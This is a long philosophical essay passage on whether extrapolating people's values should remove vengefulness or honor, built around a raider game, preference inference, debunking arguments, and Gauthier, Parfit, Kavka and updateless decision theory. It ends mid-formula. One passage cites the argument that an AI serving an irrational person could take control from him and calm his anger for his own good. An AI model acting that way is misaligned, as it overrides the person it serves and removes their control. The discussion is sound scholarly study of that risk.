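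The result also depends on whose payoffs count. As a rule utilitarian, Harsanyi did evaluate policies in one sense, since he judged moral rules by how well everyone fares under them. Suppose one raider in ten is undeterrable and raiders can always tell whether the owner would retaliate. His temper then raises his average payoff from −4 to −0.6. But an unpunished raid leaves the combined total at 0, since the raider gains what the owner loses, whereas retaliation brings the total to −12. With one raider in ten still attacking, a rule of retaliation gives an average total of −1.2, so a utilitarian would reject it. But if each raid also destroys crops worth more than about 1.3 to the owner, the rule of retaliation gives the better total.

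CEV has room for such a check. Its "knew more" condition could supply the estimates, and some readers' replies to *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* suggest how to use them. One reader proposes asking people what general principles they would want to follow in different circumstances, which amounts to asking about policies. Another says the AI should ask people's wiser selves what their present selves should want, rather than what the wiser selves want for themselves. An owner's calm, forgiving future self could then advise him to stay quick to anger for as long as there are raiders about.

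But the order of Yudkowsky's questions makes this harder. The extrapolation first settles whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition, and only then what kind of AI his volition would want. Fred could therefore give up his vengefulness before anyone had worked out how losing it would change the way other people treat him or an AI acting for him.

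## Whether vengefulness is a value, a bias or a strategy

Suppose the owner in the raider game retaliates after a raid, losing another 2 and making the raider lose 10. Before an extrapolation procedure can use this act, its designer has to decide what it shows about the owner, and at least three explanations fit.

The man who was raided may value the raider's suffering. Retaliating takes 10 units from the raider and 2 from him, so if each unit the raider loses is worth *w* to him, retaliating is a good choice by his own standards whenever *w* is above 0.2. He may instead be biased, caring only about his goods and his peace of mind and wrongly expecting revenge to restore one of them. Or revenge may be his strategy. In that case he gains nothing from the raider's loss, but he decided long ago to retaliate after every raid because raiders avoid men who do.

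| What revenge is to the owner | What the executor should do for him | When it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| A value | Make the raider suffer, in secret if necessary | When this would take too much from other things he values |
| A bias | Correct the mistake and pursue what he hoped revenge would bring | At once |
| A strategy | Keep raiders expecting retaliation | When raiders can't tell, or something cheaper deters them as well |

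A property owner who gets a gate that keeps out every future raider can give up revenge if it was only a strategy for preventing raids. If he values the raider's suffering, he will still want revenge. If his desire for revenge comes from a bias, he needs the facts about revenge more than the gate.

### Why watching the owner doesn't settle it

Observing the owner for longer can't solve this problem by itself. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's wants from their behavior. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, they proved that even complete knowledge of what a person does isn't enough to determine what he wants.

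They describe a person as having two hidden parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function *R* scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The planner *p* turns those wants into behavior, and it includes all the person's biases and limitations. Together, *R* and *p* produce the person's policy π, so *p*(*R*) = π. The machine can observe only π, and has to recover both *R* and *p* from it.

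Behavior alone can't determine what a person wants. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces the person's actual policy, π, and the pair will predict everything the person does. The owner might therefore want raiders to be rich but be very bad at getting what he wants. He might want nothing. He might want, in each situation, exactly what he does there, which would make him perfectly rational. Or he might want the opposite and always choose what he likes least. Further observation can't rule out any of these, because they all match his behavior even in situations that nobody has seen.

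Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that would write it out, and found that preferring simplicity doesn't help. Any explanation that predicts the owner's behavior can be used to generate that behavior, and a little more code turns the behavior into one of the absurd explanations, so the absurd explanations are never much longer than their rivals.

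They also argue, though without a proof, that a sensible explanation is longer. It has to specify every bias and its strength, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to an explanation's length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a man who wants the raider to suffer and plans well from one who wants the raider to prosper and plans perversely.

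Nobody seriously thinks the owner is a failed philanthropist. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and how irrational they are, and that these judgments often agree. People must therefore share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone, which the two researchers call normative assumptions. Fairly weak ones are enough to rule out the philanthropist, but they don't help us decide whether vengefulness is a value, a bias or a strategy, because each of these describes a kind of person we might actually meet.

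We could test the owner's motive by offering him revenge that neither the raider nor anyone else would ever hear about, but the test works only if we assume that he plans well, and how well he plans is part of what we want to find out. He should accept if he values the raider's suffering and refuse if revenge is only his strategy. Many of the men in Crockett's Zurich experiment accepted. But a strategist may accept because he has trained himself so thoroughly that he can't switch the habit off, and a biased man may accept because he expects to feel better.

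A wrong answer could do serious harm. Armstrong and Mindermann note that an AI serving the preferences of an irrational person would have a reason to take control from him, since it could satisfy those preferences better than he does. An AI that mistook the owner's anger for a bias might calm him for his own good, and so take away something he values or that protects him.

### Assumptions that would decide the matter

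A designer who treats an act as a mistake whenever the person later regrets it would overlook that people can regret an act without regretting the policy behind it. The owner may wish he still had the 2 he lost and yet be glad that he is a man who retaliates, just as someone may resent paying for fire insurance in a year without a fire and still renew it. If the owner might also have regretted letting the raid pass, the test could count both choices as mistakes.

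Another possibility is to take the owner at his word. The Zurich results are a reason for caution, since most of the men who punished in secret said they wanted to deter. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. In one study they cite, people who had answered a puzzle about rational choice sometimes changed their answer after hearing an argument for the other one. The owner might likewise call his revenge sensible or foolish depending on who had been talking to him.

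The designer might instead tell the owner the facts and treat any desire he then gives up as a mistake, much as Brandt's test and CEV's "knew more" condition do. This works well when the desire rests on a false belief, such as that the raider still has the stolen goods. It works less well if hours of vivid reflection have worn the desire down, because the designer must then decide whether the owner learned something or just lost a desire that mattered to him.

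Other people's judgments could also help, but they vary with who is judging. Neighbors in a district with a code of honor may consider an act of revenge sensible, while a visitor may attribute it to bad temper. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior.

The most promising option may be to look at how the owner reaches his decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, a poker player with a strong hand who stays in the game against Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. These opposite aims lead to the same choice, but anyone who could see how she reached it would know which aim she had.

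Similarly, it would suggest a strategy if the process behind the owner's rage checked who was watching before it started, and a value if the process stopped only when the raider had suffered. But to apply this test we would need to know what each part of the process represents, and we can't tell that just by looking at the brain.

Even a perfect view of the process might show that more than one account is true. On the commitment theory, deterrence explains why people desire revenge, but the owner may simply want the raider to suffer. Armstrong and Mindermann consider explaining away human irrationality by appealing to the environments in which people evolved, but object that this treats evolution's goals as ours. So the fact that vengefulness evolved as a deterrent doesn't show that the owner wants it only as one. It does raise the question of whether he would still want revenge after learning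 where the desire came from.

### Learning what anger is for

Kant held that making wrongdoers suffer is a worthy goal in itself. Joshua Greene, in *Moral Tribes* (2013), replies that it would be a remarkable coincidence if our punitive feelings matched a moral truth. Natural selection gave people these feelings because they stabilized cooperation and so helped to spread genes. It would have done so whether or not wrongdoers deserve to suffer, so having the feelings is no evidence that they do. Greene concludes that our taste for justice is probably "a useful illusion".

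This is a debunking argument, meaning one that undermines a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. Singer (2005) generalizes it in *Ethics and Intuitions*. He sees no clear reason to give common moral intuitions any authority if they are left over from our evolutionary history, though philosophers often reject moral theories for conflicting with them. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene argues that deontology, the family of moral theories built on rules and duties, is largely a rationalization, whereas consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, is more likely to come from genuine reasoning. He admits that his argument is speculative.

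An obvious objection is that concern for other people's welfare and the dislike of pain also have evolutionary origins, so if such origins discredit desert, they threaten the values that Greene and Singer want to keep. The argument also assumes a moral truth that our feelings can get wrong. Someone who thinks that morality depends entirely on what people care about can deny that such a truth exists.

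Value extrapolation makes the argument weaker still, because it starts from what people want, and a want can't be false. Parents who learn that parental love evolved because it spread genes don't usually love their children any less. The argument can still change what the owner wants if his wish depends on a belief. If he wants the raider to suffer only because he thinks justice requires it, and Greene convinces him that it doesn't, he will lose the wish. If he would want it anyway, Greene has given him no reason to stop.

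*Breakdown of Morality* (Campbell, 2012) gives a different reason to expect that understanding will weaken such a disposition. Campbell argues that moral judgments work as commitment strategies, though hardly anyone adopts them consciously, and that they motivate people partly by drawing attention away from their own motives. An owner who thinks "he deserves to suffer" feels bound by a fact about the raider, whereas an owner who thinks "I want him to suffer" can ask himself how much he wants it and whether it is worth 2. Campbell thinks awareness of how this strategy works undermines it. He would welcome that, because he thinks people would do better to give up such moral language and examine what they care about.

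Some commitments don't depend on ignorance. Campbell gives the example of an addict who deliberately commits herself by signing a contract that forces her to give money to an organization she despises if she is caught using drugs. She knows exactly how the contract works, and it still binds her because the penalty is real. An owner whose neighbors will shun him if he doesn't avenge a raid is in a similar position, and so is one who simply wants revenge and doesn't care why. The commitment is fragile when the owner's resolve depends on believing that the raider deserves it.

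He could stay safe even if his resolve weakened. Raiders stay away as long as the chance of retaliation is above 40%, so if he came to doubt his anger and retaliated after only half of all raids, raiders who knew this would still avoid him. If his doubts lowered the chance below 40%, he would lose all his protection at once.

### What neuroscience does to the wish to punish

Psychologists have tested a related idea, that people become less vengeful when they think of human behavior as mechanical. *Free Will and Punishment* (Shariff, Greene and colleagues, 2014) reports four studies, including a survey of 244 Americans. Respondents who believed more strongly in free will were more in favor of retribution, which makes offenders suffer because they deserve it. They were no more or less in favor of punishment that benefits society.

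In the second study, 46 students read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick. Half read one that rejected free will, and the others read one on another subject. They then imagined being jurors sentencing a man who had beaten someone to death. The man would first undergo a two-year treatment that was almost certain to reform him, and both sides in the case agreed that locking him up for longer would deter nobody. Students who had read the passage rejecting free will recommended roughly five years in prison after the treatment, compared with about ten in the other group.

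Next, 88 students read popular science articles before judging the same case. Although the articles never mentioned free will, students who read about brain research gave shorter sentences than those who read about nuclear power and headache remedies (an average of 3.10 against 3.83 on a seven-point scale). They also blamed the offender less, which statistically accounted for much of the difference in sentences.

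The last study followed students through a ten-week course. Average sentences fell from 3.41 to 2.91 in a neuroscience class and from 3.32 to 3.08 in a geography class. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but the difference between the two drops wasn't, so this study is weak evidence that neuroscience was responsible. Within the neuroscience class, the students who thought they had learned the most about the brain reduced their sentences the most, though grades didn't predict the size of the reduction.

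Shariff and colleagues suggest that a society could give up retribution and still punish people for practical reasons. That may be true of a state that deals with many offenders, since each punishment may deter the next crime, but it doesn't help the owner in the raider game. After a raid that won't be repeated, he has no practical reason to retaliate, just as the imaginary jurors had no practical reason to keep a reformed man in prison. His desire for retribution makes his threat credible, and the experiments seemed to weaken that desire.

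Later and larger studies cast doubt on the effect. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, recruited 1,080 people online and had half of them rewrite statements denying free will in their own words. That half's agreement with "I have free will" averaged 67 out of 100, against 83 in the control group. Some participants then learned that another worker had stolen 80 cents, and they could take up to 80 cents from that worker's pay. Those who had rewritten the statements punished about as much as the control group. The statements also didn't affect how much other participants blamed the thief.

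*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Arguments against free will reduced belief in it by about 0.29 standard deviations. In the nine experiments that measured punishment, they reduced punishment by an average of 0.15 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Small experiments tended to find larger effects, a common sign that failed ones went unpublished. Correcting for this removed the effect, though the correction isn't very reliable with only nine experiments.

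*Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* reports the same link as Shariff's survey. But the causation could run the other way. According to *Are Morally Good Actions Ever Free?*, the urge to punish leads people to see harmful acts as free, which helps them justify punishing.

Reading a passage about brains therefore probably does little to people's vengefulness. A full extrapolation might still change it, though. The experiments changed beliefs only slightly, and Genschow and colleagues found that the change seemed to fade within a single session, whereas an idealized version of a person would understand far more and never forget it.

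### Could people give up resentment?

In another study, Monroe and colleagues found that people's moral judgments depended strongly on whether the offender seemed able to choose. General arguments about free will again had no effect on those judgments.

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that resentment is a response to the ill will or indifference that others show us. We drop it when we learn that the person who stepped on our hand had been pushed, or is too young or too ill to know better. We can also step back and see anyone as a problem to manage or treat, and we sometimes do this for relief. But Strawson thought that people could not live like that all the time, because ordinary love, friendship and gratitude would disappear along with resentment. He did not believe that a general theory about the causes of behavior could make us live that way.

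Strawson added that if people could somehow choose whether to keep feelings like resentment, it would be rational to decide by what human life would gain or lose, and the truth of determinism would not settle the matter. This second point matters more for value extrapolation, because an AI isn't limited to changes that living people could manage. It could describe in detail what the owner would be like without resentment, and the owner would then have to compare the two lives. In Strawson's view, an owner who gave up resentment would lose much more than protection from raiders. Strawson may have tied these feelings together too tightly, though, since some people love their friends deeply and hardly ever bear a grudge.

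### Whether anger can be correct

Whether anger is the right response to a raid is a separate question. In *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that it usually isn't. Like Aristotle, she holds that anger normally includes a wish for payback, even if only a hope that the offender's life will go badly. Ruining the raider won't bring back the owner's goods, so an owner who thinks it will somehow restore what he lost is confused.

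Nussbaum thinks payback makes sense only if the owner minds that the raid lowered his status relative to the raider's, because then bringing the raider down does help. Even in that case, she thinks he cares far too much about rank, a criticism that applies directly to honor. She approves of a rarer kind of anger, in which a person thinks that something is outrageous and must not happen again, and turns straight to preventing it.

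Nussbaum's argument supports the view that revenge is a bias, but only for people who expect it to repair something. An owner can want the raider to suffer without believing that this will restore anything. A policy of retaliation doesn't involve any confusion either, since its benefit is that it prevents raids. Nussbaum accepts that anger can deter, but she thinks this kind of deterrence is more likely to lead to further aggression than to a stable peace.

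In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), Amia Srinivasan argues that whether anger is apt is a separate question from whether it is useful. Anger is apt when it is a proportionate response to a real wrong. A woman whose anger would make her violent husband more violent has a strong reason to stay calm, but her anger would still be apt because he has wronged her. Srinivasan thinks anger can be a way of appreciating injustice, and she compares this to appreciating beauty, which has a value beyond knowing that something is beautiful. On this view, victims who have to suppress apt anger to protect themselves suffer a further injustice.

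This is a serious objection to any procedure that would remove anger just because it harms the person who feels it. Such a procedure would treat an accurate response to a wrong as a defect. But Srinivasan's argument gives much less support to vengeance. She denies that anger has to include a wish for revenge, since someone betrayed by a friend may only want the friend to recognize the betrayal. Many of Molnar's participants seem to have wanted something similar when they accepted a smaller penalty that came with an explanation. A raider who expects only justified indignation still keeps his 4, so he has no reason to stay away.

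### Keeping part of a decision process as an end

The owner might also want to keep his vengefulness whether or not it is apt or useful. Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, raised this possibility about anticipation, the feeling of looking forward to or dreading one's own future experiences. If technology could copy and merge minds, it might become unclear which experiences a person should anticipate, and UDT makes decisions without anticipation. Dai was still reluctant to give the feeling up, and compared himself to a religious person who thinks faith is irrational but finds it comforting and central to human life. He suggested that people value some parts of their decision process as ends in themselves, and may keep them as luxuries after they stop being useful.

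Yudkowsky replied that people lose such a thing without deciding to, once they learn enough to see that the idea never made sense. Dai wasn't convinced. He saw no reason why evolution, with its limited foresight, would have made human minds so flexible, and he wanted to make such an important decision consciously. Yudkowsky's reply is even less convincing for vengefulness, because a plain wish for the raider to suffer doesn't rest on a confusion that knowledge could clear up.

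The owner could keep the feeling of rage as a luxury and let a calm executor decide what to do. But this would not protect him, because raiders care about what will happen to them, not about what he feels. If he also keeps retaliation as an end in itself, and raiders know it, his vengefulness can benefit him by deterring them, because he would retaliate whether or not it was useful.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has suggested that an earlier self might choose such an end deliberately. Ngo noticed that in one version of UDT, an earlier self that knows less chooses the policy but judges it by the later self's values. He found this suspicious, because an agent that goes back far enough to forget who and where it is may not know what it cares about either. He proposed that the earlier self might use its own preferences, including those about how its values should develop, to choose both the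 later self's values and its policy. He thought this sounded odd, but no odder than letting the earlier self dictate what the later one does.

In the raider game, an owner who cares only about his goods might choose to become someone who values the suffering of anyone who raids him, with *w* above 0.2. He would then retaliate willingly after a raid. His vengefulness would be a strategy for his earlier self and a value for his later self, and neither self would be making a mistake. Ngo remarks that someone who gets very angry at a certain kind of mistreatment is much harder to mistreat in that way. He suggests, half provocatively, that trauma may be evolution's version of UDT, in which a part of the mind keeps influencing decisions but stops learning. He adds that such commitments often work badly because people acquire them too early to find better alternatives.

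Choosing a value is also riskier than choosing a policy. The policy "retaliate if raided" gives the owner no reason to harm a man who raids somebody else, but a general desire to see raiders suffer might lead him to look for victims. The earlier self would therefore have to choose the new value very precisely.

One reader of Ngo's proposal objected that UDT could already handle it by treating what one turns out to value as another observation. Ngo answered that people can't observe their values directly and have to infer them from experience by some rule, which the earlier self would have to choose. He also saw no standard way to compare outcomes for selves with different values, so he had the earlier self judge by its own preferences. He offered the proposal tentatively, and it left him doubtful about UDT's whole approach of going back to an earlier self.

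If the earlier self judges by its own preferences, and those preferences concern only the owner's goods, the new value has to pass Hirshleifer's test for emotions, which ignores any satisfaction from revenge. A temper that raiders can't see will usually fail that test.

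## Whether a rational agent carries out a threat that has failed

So far we have treated the calculating owner in the raider game, who lets a raid go, as the rational one. Some philosophers deny that a fully rational owner would let it go. If he would retaliate simply because his threat had been worth making, extrapolation could remove his temper without exposing him to raids. If he would let the raid go, extrapolation might leave him at −4 instead of 0.

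### The robber and the drug

Parfit borrowed Schelling's case of a man who drugs himself so that a robber's threats won't work. He thought it rational to take the drug, but thought what the man does under its influence irrational. David Gauthier, who spent much of his career arguing that it is rational to keep agreements, objected that the man's crazy behavior is rational on anybody's view, because it is useful for convincing the robber that threats won't work.

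Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies by changing the case. The robber now watches the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the man's behavior afterwards makes no difference. The man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The drug still protects him, but these acts only do harm, and it is hard to see how the drug's benefits could make them rational.

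A visible temper protects the owner in much the same way. On Parfit's view, a calm owner should acquire one if he can, even though it will make him retaliate irrationally if he is raided anyway.

### Kavka's puzzles

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) found a similar conflict in morality. Suppose a nation can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because spies would discover a bluff. Retaliating after an attack would kill millions of innocent people and do too little good to justify their deaths. Kavka argues that the nation's leader would be right to form this intention, even though it would be wrong to carry it out. We usually condemn an intention because of the act it leads to, but this one can prevent the attack, in which case the nation never retaliates.

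A good and rational leader can't form the intention to retaliate, however, because he knows he would have conclusive reasons not to. Kavka calls him "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". A vengeful leader can form it, because he wants to punish attackers whatever the harm to others. The good leader may therefore have a duty to corrupt himself, perhaps through reeducation that he hopes will make him willing to retaliate. A leader who is already corrupt may have a duty not to reform.

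That last conclusion is awkward for CEV, which is partly a program of reform. If Kavka is right, a vengeful person can sometimes do wrong by becoming better. His argument applies only when a catastrophe is at stake and the threat is unlikely to fail, and he expects few real cases to qualify, because bluffing usually works. A raid on one farm would not qualify. But the owner faces the same conflict in his own interests, since intending to carry out the threat saves him 4 and carrying it out loses him 2.

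Kavka's other puzzle, *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983), involves no threat or victims. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, you will receive the money hours before the time to drink. You may then change your mind. The contract rules out hypnosis and outside incentives, such as hiring a killer to shoot you if you don't drink.

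You would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But you know that by tomorrow afternoon you will already have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. So you expect not to drink, which means you don't intend to. Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe. A calm owner has the same problem. He would like to intend to retaliate, but he can't form that intention just because it would be useful.

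### Gauthier's defense of retaliation

*Morals by Agreement* (Gauthier, 1986) compares straightforward maximizers, who always do what they expect to be best for themselves, with constrained maximizers, who keep agreements with people likely to keep them too, even when they would gain by cheating. If others can usually tell the two apart, constrained maximizers get more chances to cooperate and do better overall. Frank relied on guilt to hold such people to their word, but Gauthier thought reason could do it, because an act that comes from a rational disposition is itself rational.

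He had already applied this idea to nuclear threats in 1984. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) sets out the argument: intending to retaliate is rational because it is the best way to prevent an attack, and nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational. So retaliation must be rational too, even though it makes things worse for the person who carries it out. *Nuclear Intentions* (Dworkin 1985) likewise argues that if a threat is morally legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate moral justification.

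But the argument works just as well in reverse. If retaliation is irrational, and nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, then intending to retaliate is irrational, however useful it would be. MacIntosh reports an objection by Mark Vorobej that favors the reversed argument. Suppose we judge dispositions instead of acts. The best disposition before a raid is to retaliate, but afterwards there is nothing left to deter, so the best disposition is to let the raid go. An owner who acts on whichever disposition is best would therefore switch. Gauthier can reply that an owner who would switch deters nobody, but this shows only that being unable to switch would be useful.

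### Judging the intention and the act separately

In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (Lewis 1984), the philosopher David Lewis argues that a rational intention to retaliate doesn't make retaliating rational, so it can be right to form the intention today and wrong to act on it tomorrow. Gauthier had called this inconsistent, because anyone who accepts a policy must accept the acts it requires. Parfit answers that the policy doesn't need the acts, since the intention is what deters and any retaliation is an unwelcome side effect.

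Lewis considers a possible defense of Gauthier. To form the intention to retaliate, the owner might have to give himself a desire for revenge, and retaliating would then satisfy that desire. Lewis replies that if the new desire clashed with everything else the owner wanted, retaliating would be rational only in a minimal sense. The case for calling retaliation rational would be stronger for a man whose vengefulness has always fitted the rest of his character.

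Lewis also doubts that anyone could remove vengefulness without weakening loyalty. He sees it as "part of a package deal" with loyalty, since a man with no inclination to treat his country's enemies as his own might not really love his country. He condemns massive nuclear revenge because it would fall mostly on people who had no part in the attack. A designer who agreed with him would try to direct vengefulness at the people responsible before considering whether to remove it.

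Lewis thinks the philosophers' paradox has nothing to do with actual US policy, because after a real attack nobody could know that a counterattack would be useless. Real owners are often in a similar position, since they can't be sure that a raider won't return.

Parfit tests Gauthier's principle with a story about ignoring threats. You and I are on a desert island and can read each other perfectly. You keep threatening to set off a bomb to make me your slave, so I make myself into someone who ignores threats. Then, in a careless moment, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational for me to refuse and die. He later said I need not stick to a disposition once I know acquiring it has made my life worse. So Parfit supposes that the disposition once saved my life, and that a rescue party has just landed and will free me if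 I hand over the coconut. Under Gauthier's revised principle, I should still refuse.

Gauthier also argued that people do better if they accept his view of rationality. Parfit replies that a belief can be useful and false. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only someone called Bertie in a pink bow tie can act rationally, they would have a good reason to acquire the belief, but it would still be false. Extrapolation corrects false beliefs, so if Parfit is right and an owner's resolve rests on accepting Gauthier's theory, an owner who "knew more" would lose his resolve and the protection it gave him.

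### Gauthier changes his mind

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew his defense of retaliation but continued to defend keeping promises. On his new view, a person should keep a commitment if doing so will leave him at least as well off as he would have been had he made no commitment. Otherwise the commitment has proved foolish, and he should do whatever is best for him from now on.

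The traveler who promised $1,000 for a lift out of the desert should pay, because without the promise he would have died there. He should pay even if he learns in town that the driver would have accepted $500. The person in the toxin puzzle should drink the toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Critics call drinking it mad, but Gauthier thinks it is mad to be someone who would refuse.

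The owner's threat fails the test because carrying it out leaves him at −6, whereas the raid would have left him at −4 if he had never made the threat. He therefore can't rationally retaliate, and because he knows this in advance, he can't sincerely threaten to. According to Gauthier, the owner knows that his threat failed, so by retaliating he would persist in a course that he can see has made his life worse, whereas the traveler keeps a promise that he knows has worked.

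The test also rules out some useful promises, as Gauthier's example shows. A farmer wants his neighbor's help with the harvest and offers to help in return. If both help, the farmer has a four in five chance of getting 8 and otherwise gets 0. If neither helps, he gets 5. Promising to help whatever happens would therefore be worth 6.4 on average. But when he is unlucky, he would have been better off promising nothing, so the test lets him break his word. The neighbor gets 10 if the farmer returns the help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 if neither helps. Since the farmer would keep his promise only four times in five, the neighbor would average only 8 by helping. He therefore refuses, and both do worse on average than if the farmer always kept his promise.

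Gauthier partly repairs this by applying the test to whole policies. Suppose an owner's policy of retaliation deters nine of ten would-be raiders. After retaliating against the tenth, he is at −6, whereas ten raids would have left him at −40 without the policy, so retaliation now passes the test. It would fail if punishing the tenth raider meant losing 50, because the owner would end at −54. Gauthier calls threats of this kind apocalyptic and thinks no rational person can sincerely make them. So a man who would ruin himself over a modest theft has a protection that a rational person can't have, unless the policy had saved him more than he would lose by retaliating.

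The coconut story is a problem for this repair. The owner has already avoided nine raids and keeps that benefit whether or not he retaliates against the tenth raider, so it is unclear why that benefit should give him a reason to lose another 2.

### Resolve and regret

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) evaluates whole plans. Some people, like the calculating traveler in the desert, reject a plan because they foresee that they would abandon it. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and then carries it out because he resolved to. McClennen wanted rationality to be "a positive capacity, not a liability" (quoted in Preston Greene's *Rationality and Success*, 2013).

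A resolute traveler pays, and a resolute owner would seem to retaliate for the same reason, since a plan to retaliate looked best before the raid. But McClennen also describes resolve as cooperation between a person's earlier and later selves, and cooperation should benefit both. The traveler who reaches town is alive because of his earlier resolve, while the owner who has been raided has gained nothing from his and would lose another 2 by retaliating. Read this way, McClennen's theory supports promises better than single threats, much as Gauthier's later view does.

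Michael Bratman, known for his theory of planning, thinks this kind of resolve goes too far. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), he argues that people control only what they do from now on, so the fact that a plan was useful earlier is no reason to carry it out. He still gives plans some authority. Suppose someone decided to stop after one glass of wine and now wants another. If at the end of the evening he would regret the second glass, and would be glad to have refused it, he has a reason to stick to his plan. But someone who drank the toxin would regret it, because he already had the money, so Bratman thinks he shouldn't drink it.

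If the traveler and the owner care only about material payoffs, the traveler would regret paying and the owner would regret retaliating. A man of honor might not, because he could be ashamed for years of having cheated the driver who saved him or let a raid go unpunished. The regret test might then support both acts, but only because of values he already has. An extrapolation that first removed his sense of honor would also remove that regret, and so would give him no reason to pay or retaliate.

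### What philosophers still dispute

One open question is whether rationality can require people to change what they want. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that neither of Gauthier's theories makes it rational to keep promises or carry out threats. He proposes that when a commitment would be useful, a rational person first changes his aims so that he wants to carry it out. The traveler, for example, comes to care more about keeping his word than about $1,000. Many philosophers would call this bad faith, but MacIntosh argues that their position leads to contradictions. MacIntosh's proposal resembles Ngo's suggestion that an earlier self could choose a later self's values.

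Preston Greene keeps a person's aims fixed but evaluates their options from an earlier point. Under his rule, inceptive maximization, a person should follow the plan that had the highest expected value at the beginning, instead of choosing the act that is best now. Updateless decision theory formalizes a similar idea. Greene admits that this may seem bizarre, but he thinks we should judge a theory of rationality by how well people do when they follow it. Parfit would answer that benefiting from a disposition doesn't make the acts it causes rational. The two sides disagree about what "rational" means at least as much as about what happens to people who make threats.

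The toxin puzzle has no agreed solution either. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) built a mathematical model to find the best course of action and concluded that the optimal action under the model was irrational.

Schwenkler, in *How Temptation Works*, points out that people can fail to carry out a decision without ever revising it, because decisions often leave open exactly what they require. His example is a writer who spends a morning on coffee, email and his bibliography, believing throughout that he is working on his paper. An owner who has resolved to punish raiders could similarly spend months preparing and never set out. Raiders who know he is like this have little to fear, even if he never changes his mind.

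### What extrapolation would remove

The table shows what a fully rational traveler and owner would do on each view. Both start out caring only about material payoffs, and each meets the other party only once.

| How a rational person decides | Does the traveler pay? | Does the owner retaliate? |
|---|---|---|
| By the effects of the act from now on | No | No |
| By whether the disposition was worth having | Yes | Yes |
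| By comparison with having made no commitment | Yes | No, unless a wider policy has left him better off |
| By the plan that looked best at the start | Yes | Yes |
| By what he would regret afterwards | No | No |
| By first changing his aims | Yes, because he now cares about his word | Yes, because he now wants revenge |

If Gauthier's early view is right, or if rational people follow whatever plan looked best at the start, an extrapolation that makes people fully rational can remove both honor and vengefulness, and the traveler will still pay and the owner will still retaliate. They will be as well off as before if drivers and raiders can recognize their rationality as easily as they recognized a blush or a temper.

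If Parfit and Lewis are right, removing the traits does harm. The traveler dies in the desert, the driver loses his fee, and raiders return to the owner's farm. A designer who accepts their view shouldn't discard a disposition just because it leads to irrational acts. He should ask whether the person would have reason to acquire it beforehand. For honor, the answer will often be yes, and the other party will usually agree. For vengefulness, as with the owner's temper, the answer depends on how visible the trait is and what share of opponents can't be deterred.

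Gauthier's later view makes honor safer to remove than vengefulness, because a rational person would keep most of his promises without it. Nothing would replace vengefulness in a single encounter, so the owner would lose the protection it gave him. Gauthier suggests that threats might be pointless among fully rational people, because the rational response could be to resist them. But that would do little to protect an owner whose raiders haven't been through the same extrapolation.

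On MacIntosh's view, extrapolation could even add vengefulness to someone who has none. If raiders can tell what a calm owner wants, he would see that he is better off wanting raiders to suffer, and would make himself want it.

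## How updateless decision theory compares with anger and honor

Updateless decision theory (UDT) can lead an owner to retaliate without anger or any change in what he wants. He works out which policy looked best before the raid and carries it out afterwards. If UDT could fully replace anger and honor, an extrapolation procedure could safely remove both.

### Three rules for choosing

An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) and has observed *o* chooses the action *a* that maximizes

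Σ P(outcome | do(*a*), *o*) × U(outcome).

The sum runs over all possible outcomes, P is the probability of each, and U is how much the agent wants it. The "do" means the agent counts only what the action would cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the evidence an act provides about the world doesn't count. After a raid, *o* includes the raid, which retaliating can't undo. Retaliating would give the owner −6 and not retaliating −4, so the owner doesn't retaliate.

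Wei Dai proposed the updateless alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He treats the agent as a computer program that receives an input, containing all its memories and sensations, and returns an output. Other parts of the world may run copies of this program or predict what it will return, so its output affects them as well. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, as a formula. On receiving input X, the agent returns the output Y that maximizes

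Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

Here E is a complete history of everything the agent cares about, and M is the probability that this history would occur if the program returned Y on input X. The sum includes histories in which the agent never receives X. For the owner, X is the news of a raid, so the sum includes histories in which the raider foresaw retaliation and stayed home. Those histories count in favor of retaliating, even though the owner now knows that he isn't in one of them.

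In UDT 1.1, the agent first finds the policy *f* that maximizes

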